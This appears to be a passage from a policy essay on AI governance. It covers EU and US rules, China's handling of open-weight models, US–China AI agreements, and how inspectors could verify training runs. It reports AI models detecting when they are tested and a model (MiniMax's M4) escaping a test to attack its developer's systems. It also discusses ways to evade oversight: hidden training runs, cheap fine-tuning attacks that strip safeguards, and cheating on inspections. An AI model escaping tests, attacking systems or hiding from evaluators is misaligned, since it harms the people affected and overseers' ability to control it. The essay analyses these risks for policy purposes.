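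The Act narrows the difference between careful and careless developers, because Mistral can't lawfully skip safety tests that Anthropic has to run. But it doesn't set a minimum time for testing or limit how quickly a company can release a model. A company that satisfies the Commission after three weeks of testing can still launch before a rival that chose to test for two months.

### Bills in the US Congress

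The United States has no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is the right time to check open-weight models because released weights can't be recalled. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

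These powers would work well against xAI or OpenAI but much less well against Moonshot, because no American regulator can stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights there. A law that bound only the developers American regulators can reach could even give the others an advantage, as opponents of American regulation fear.

Congress could reduce this problem by regulating the companies that host models. Many customers rent the largest open-weight models, often from American hosts. If hosts could run only tested models, the rule would cover much of Moonshot's American business and give Moonshot a commercial reason to submit to the tests. The rule wouldn't stop a well-equipped criminal group from running its own copy.

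### What Beijing might do about open weights

The Chinese government has much more power over Moonshot than Washington or Brussels does. In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open source and secure, controllable AI, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster sees nothing new in this pairing. Xi said in 2014 that security and development depend on each other, and China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. The phrase about encouraging open source dates back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed.

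Analysts disagree about whether China will restrict open-weight models. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted in the South China Morning Post a week before Xi spoke (Shen, 2026), thinks that as these models approach the abilities of Claude Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too dangerous to release. The Wire China also suggested in July that limits might now be necessary. Others took Xi's line on open source as proof that China had chosen open source.

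Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided whether to restrict open models. He thinks it is more likely to do so because of cyberattacks on Chinese interests than because dissidents can use the models to organise, as is often predicted. He points out that anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. The government has to weigh the risk of cyberattacks against the benefits of open release, including goodwill abroad, possible customers for Chinese cloud services, and pressure on the prices of American companies.

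Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek have since set their own limits on what they release. This may make a government ban less likely, because officials could leave the decision to the companies as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

A ban would also solve only part of the problem for careful American developers. It would stop criminals from downloading new Chinese models, which would weaken the argument that restraint is futile. But Chinese companies could still sell access to those models and compete for the same customers. Foreign testers would also know less about how dangerous the newest models were, because they have learned much of what they know about Chinese models by running the weights themselves.

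### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, which China's commerce ministry said was part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

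Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The two sides agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

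Neither text defines an incident or says how quickly a government must report one. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still building the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A hotline between governments would not stop companies from racing, but it could still be valuable. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident rather than an attack.

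Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment;
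2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord matters to the racing argument mainly because xAI signed it, and an outside audit could show whether that company has become more careful. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not cover Mistral or any Chinese developer. The first layer is also hard to apply to open weights once other people are running them.

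Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this agreement and reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

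| Occasion in 2026 | What is in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's visit to Washington, September | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a plan for an incident channel | In November, Bessent said the two countries were still building the channel |
| White House accord, September | Four layers of checks at American companies | Trump called the accord morally binding |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Xi's own call for human control of AI, in China's account | Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions |

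Trump and Xi still disagree about rules for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But in July Xi also promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House sees as a way to counterbalance American influence over global norms. Chatham House argues that both governments concentrate on who may have AI models and neglect what the models do.

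Trump and Xi could take the talks further at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng expects them to meet (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). At best, the written record gives them a starting point for negotiating limits but does not yet set any.

### What inspectors would have to check

If the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without inspection, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, what it uses them for, and whether its finished models have passed honestly run tests.

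Chips are the easiest of these to monitor because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Governments could keep a register of them from the factory onwards, look for large data centres in satellite images and electricity records, and send inspectors to count the chips.

How well this works depends largely on the size of the training run. A modern AI chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 32,000 chips 90 days and use roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it. A run of 10²⁵, about the estimated size of V4 Pro's, would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and could fit in an ordinary data centre. Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 start at 10,000, so an unregistered stock of 3,200 is quite possible.

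Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full account of each training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and compare their records with the developer's account.
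4. They repeat parts of the training to check that the account really produces those weights.

The inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden run uses 5% of the registered chips and inspectors pick 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one chip used in the run. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about and whose records nobody can falsify.

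Inspectors who evaluate a model have to confirm that it is the one the company uses. They can compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Judging whether the test results reflect how the model behaves outside tests is harder, now that models can often detect when they are being tested.

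Few of these methods are ready for use between rivals. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds no common standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out. It also notes that outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power restricts them less every year.

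Distrust makes verification harder, because an inspector who can verify a training run may also learn how to copy it. Chips that report on themselves raise similar fears. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Tracking could help enforce an agreement, but Beijing had reason to see it as a way to enforce US export controls.

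### Why published weights are harder to cover

Open-weight models are hard to control, but anyone can download one and test it without asking the developer for access or relying on the developer's reported results. An agreement that required only honest testing would therefore be easier to verify for DeepSeek than for OpenAI.

Inspection becomes difficult after a model is released, because inspectors would have to watch everyone with a copy and suitable hardware rather than a few developers. Modifying a model also takes far less computing power than training one. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its 6.9-billion-parameter models with 300 million tokens of hostile training text. By a standard rule of thumb, this takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ in total, which the chip in the earlier example could finish in nine hours. The same attack on a model as large as Kimi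 K3 would take at most about 400 times as much computation, or 72 chips for two days. That is 20,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ calculations, and a register of large data centres would not reveal it.

An agreement would therefore have to cover open-weight models before their release. Only a small number of companies can train these models near the frontier, which makes such an agreement more practical. According to Fudan University's analysis, a pause could never cover the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. That is true of AI research generally, but most of those groups can't afford a frontier training run. The number of companies that can is still growing, though, and Xiaomi and Meituan recently joined them.

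### Would China join?

China has good reasons to accept a limit. A model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen would threaten Chinese people as much as Americans, and few governments care more about control than China's. Xi has now raised the subject in Shanghai and Shenzhen. MiniMax's report that M4 could break out of a test and attack the company's own systems suggests that Chinese models now pose this danger too.

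Some leading Chinese scientists made a similar case before the current talks. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei's waiting period targets much the same process.

A joint limit could also suit China strategically. If AI speeds up AI research, the country with more chips, currently the United States, may pull further ahead every month. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, which fits the view that it isn't racing. If Beijing agreed to a limit, it could enforce it at home more easily than most governments could. Webster has no doubt that it can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

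One argument against an agreement is that China is behind, and a common slowdown might keep it in second place. The people proposing a slowdown also often want to keep the chip controls. The Fudan analysis responded to *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report that called for a coordinated and verifiable slowdown. The analysis links that call to Anthropic's plan to sell shares, filed three days earlier, and reports the view that a pause would raise barriers for new competitors and extend Anthropic's advantage. Chinese officials who read Anthropic's proposal this way have little reason to accept it on trust.

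China would also have to worry about American cheating. The Fudan analysis notes that in May 2026 eight American companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where foreign inspectors are unlikely to be allowed. Using a model there is different from training one, but the agreements make American promises harder to check. The US government also has not bound its own companies by law. Bessent told CNBC that American labs must keep their lead because "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

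Both governments would be tempted to cheat. Suppose they agreed to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly continued at full speed. It would gain half a month for every month it went undetected, or six weeks if inspectors caught it after three months. A United States with a six-month lead would still be ahead, so verification that detects cheating within a few months might be enough for a modest slowdown. But if automated research had made progress several times faster, the same three months could be decisive, and each side would want much stronger checks before it agreed.

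The pace of AI development also makes negotiation difficult. Anthropic cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for verification, but according to the Fudan analysis, missiles changed slowly, whereas developers could produce several generations of AI models before diplomats finished a treaty. An agreement would have to let inspectors revise its limits without renegotiating the whole text.

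China therefore seems more likely to accept narrow commitments than a long slowdown. Both countries could gain from reporting incidents and from testing models for biological and hacking dangers before publishing their weights, and neither would have to give up its position in the race. Washington would probably have to offer something in return for a longer slowdown, and Beijing most obviously wants relief from the chip controls. As in Stafford and Trager's bargain, the United States would then trade away part of its lead, so it would need to trust the inspections.
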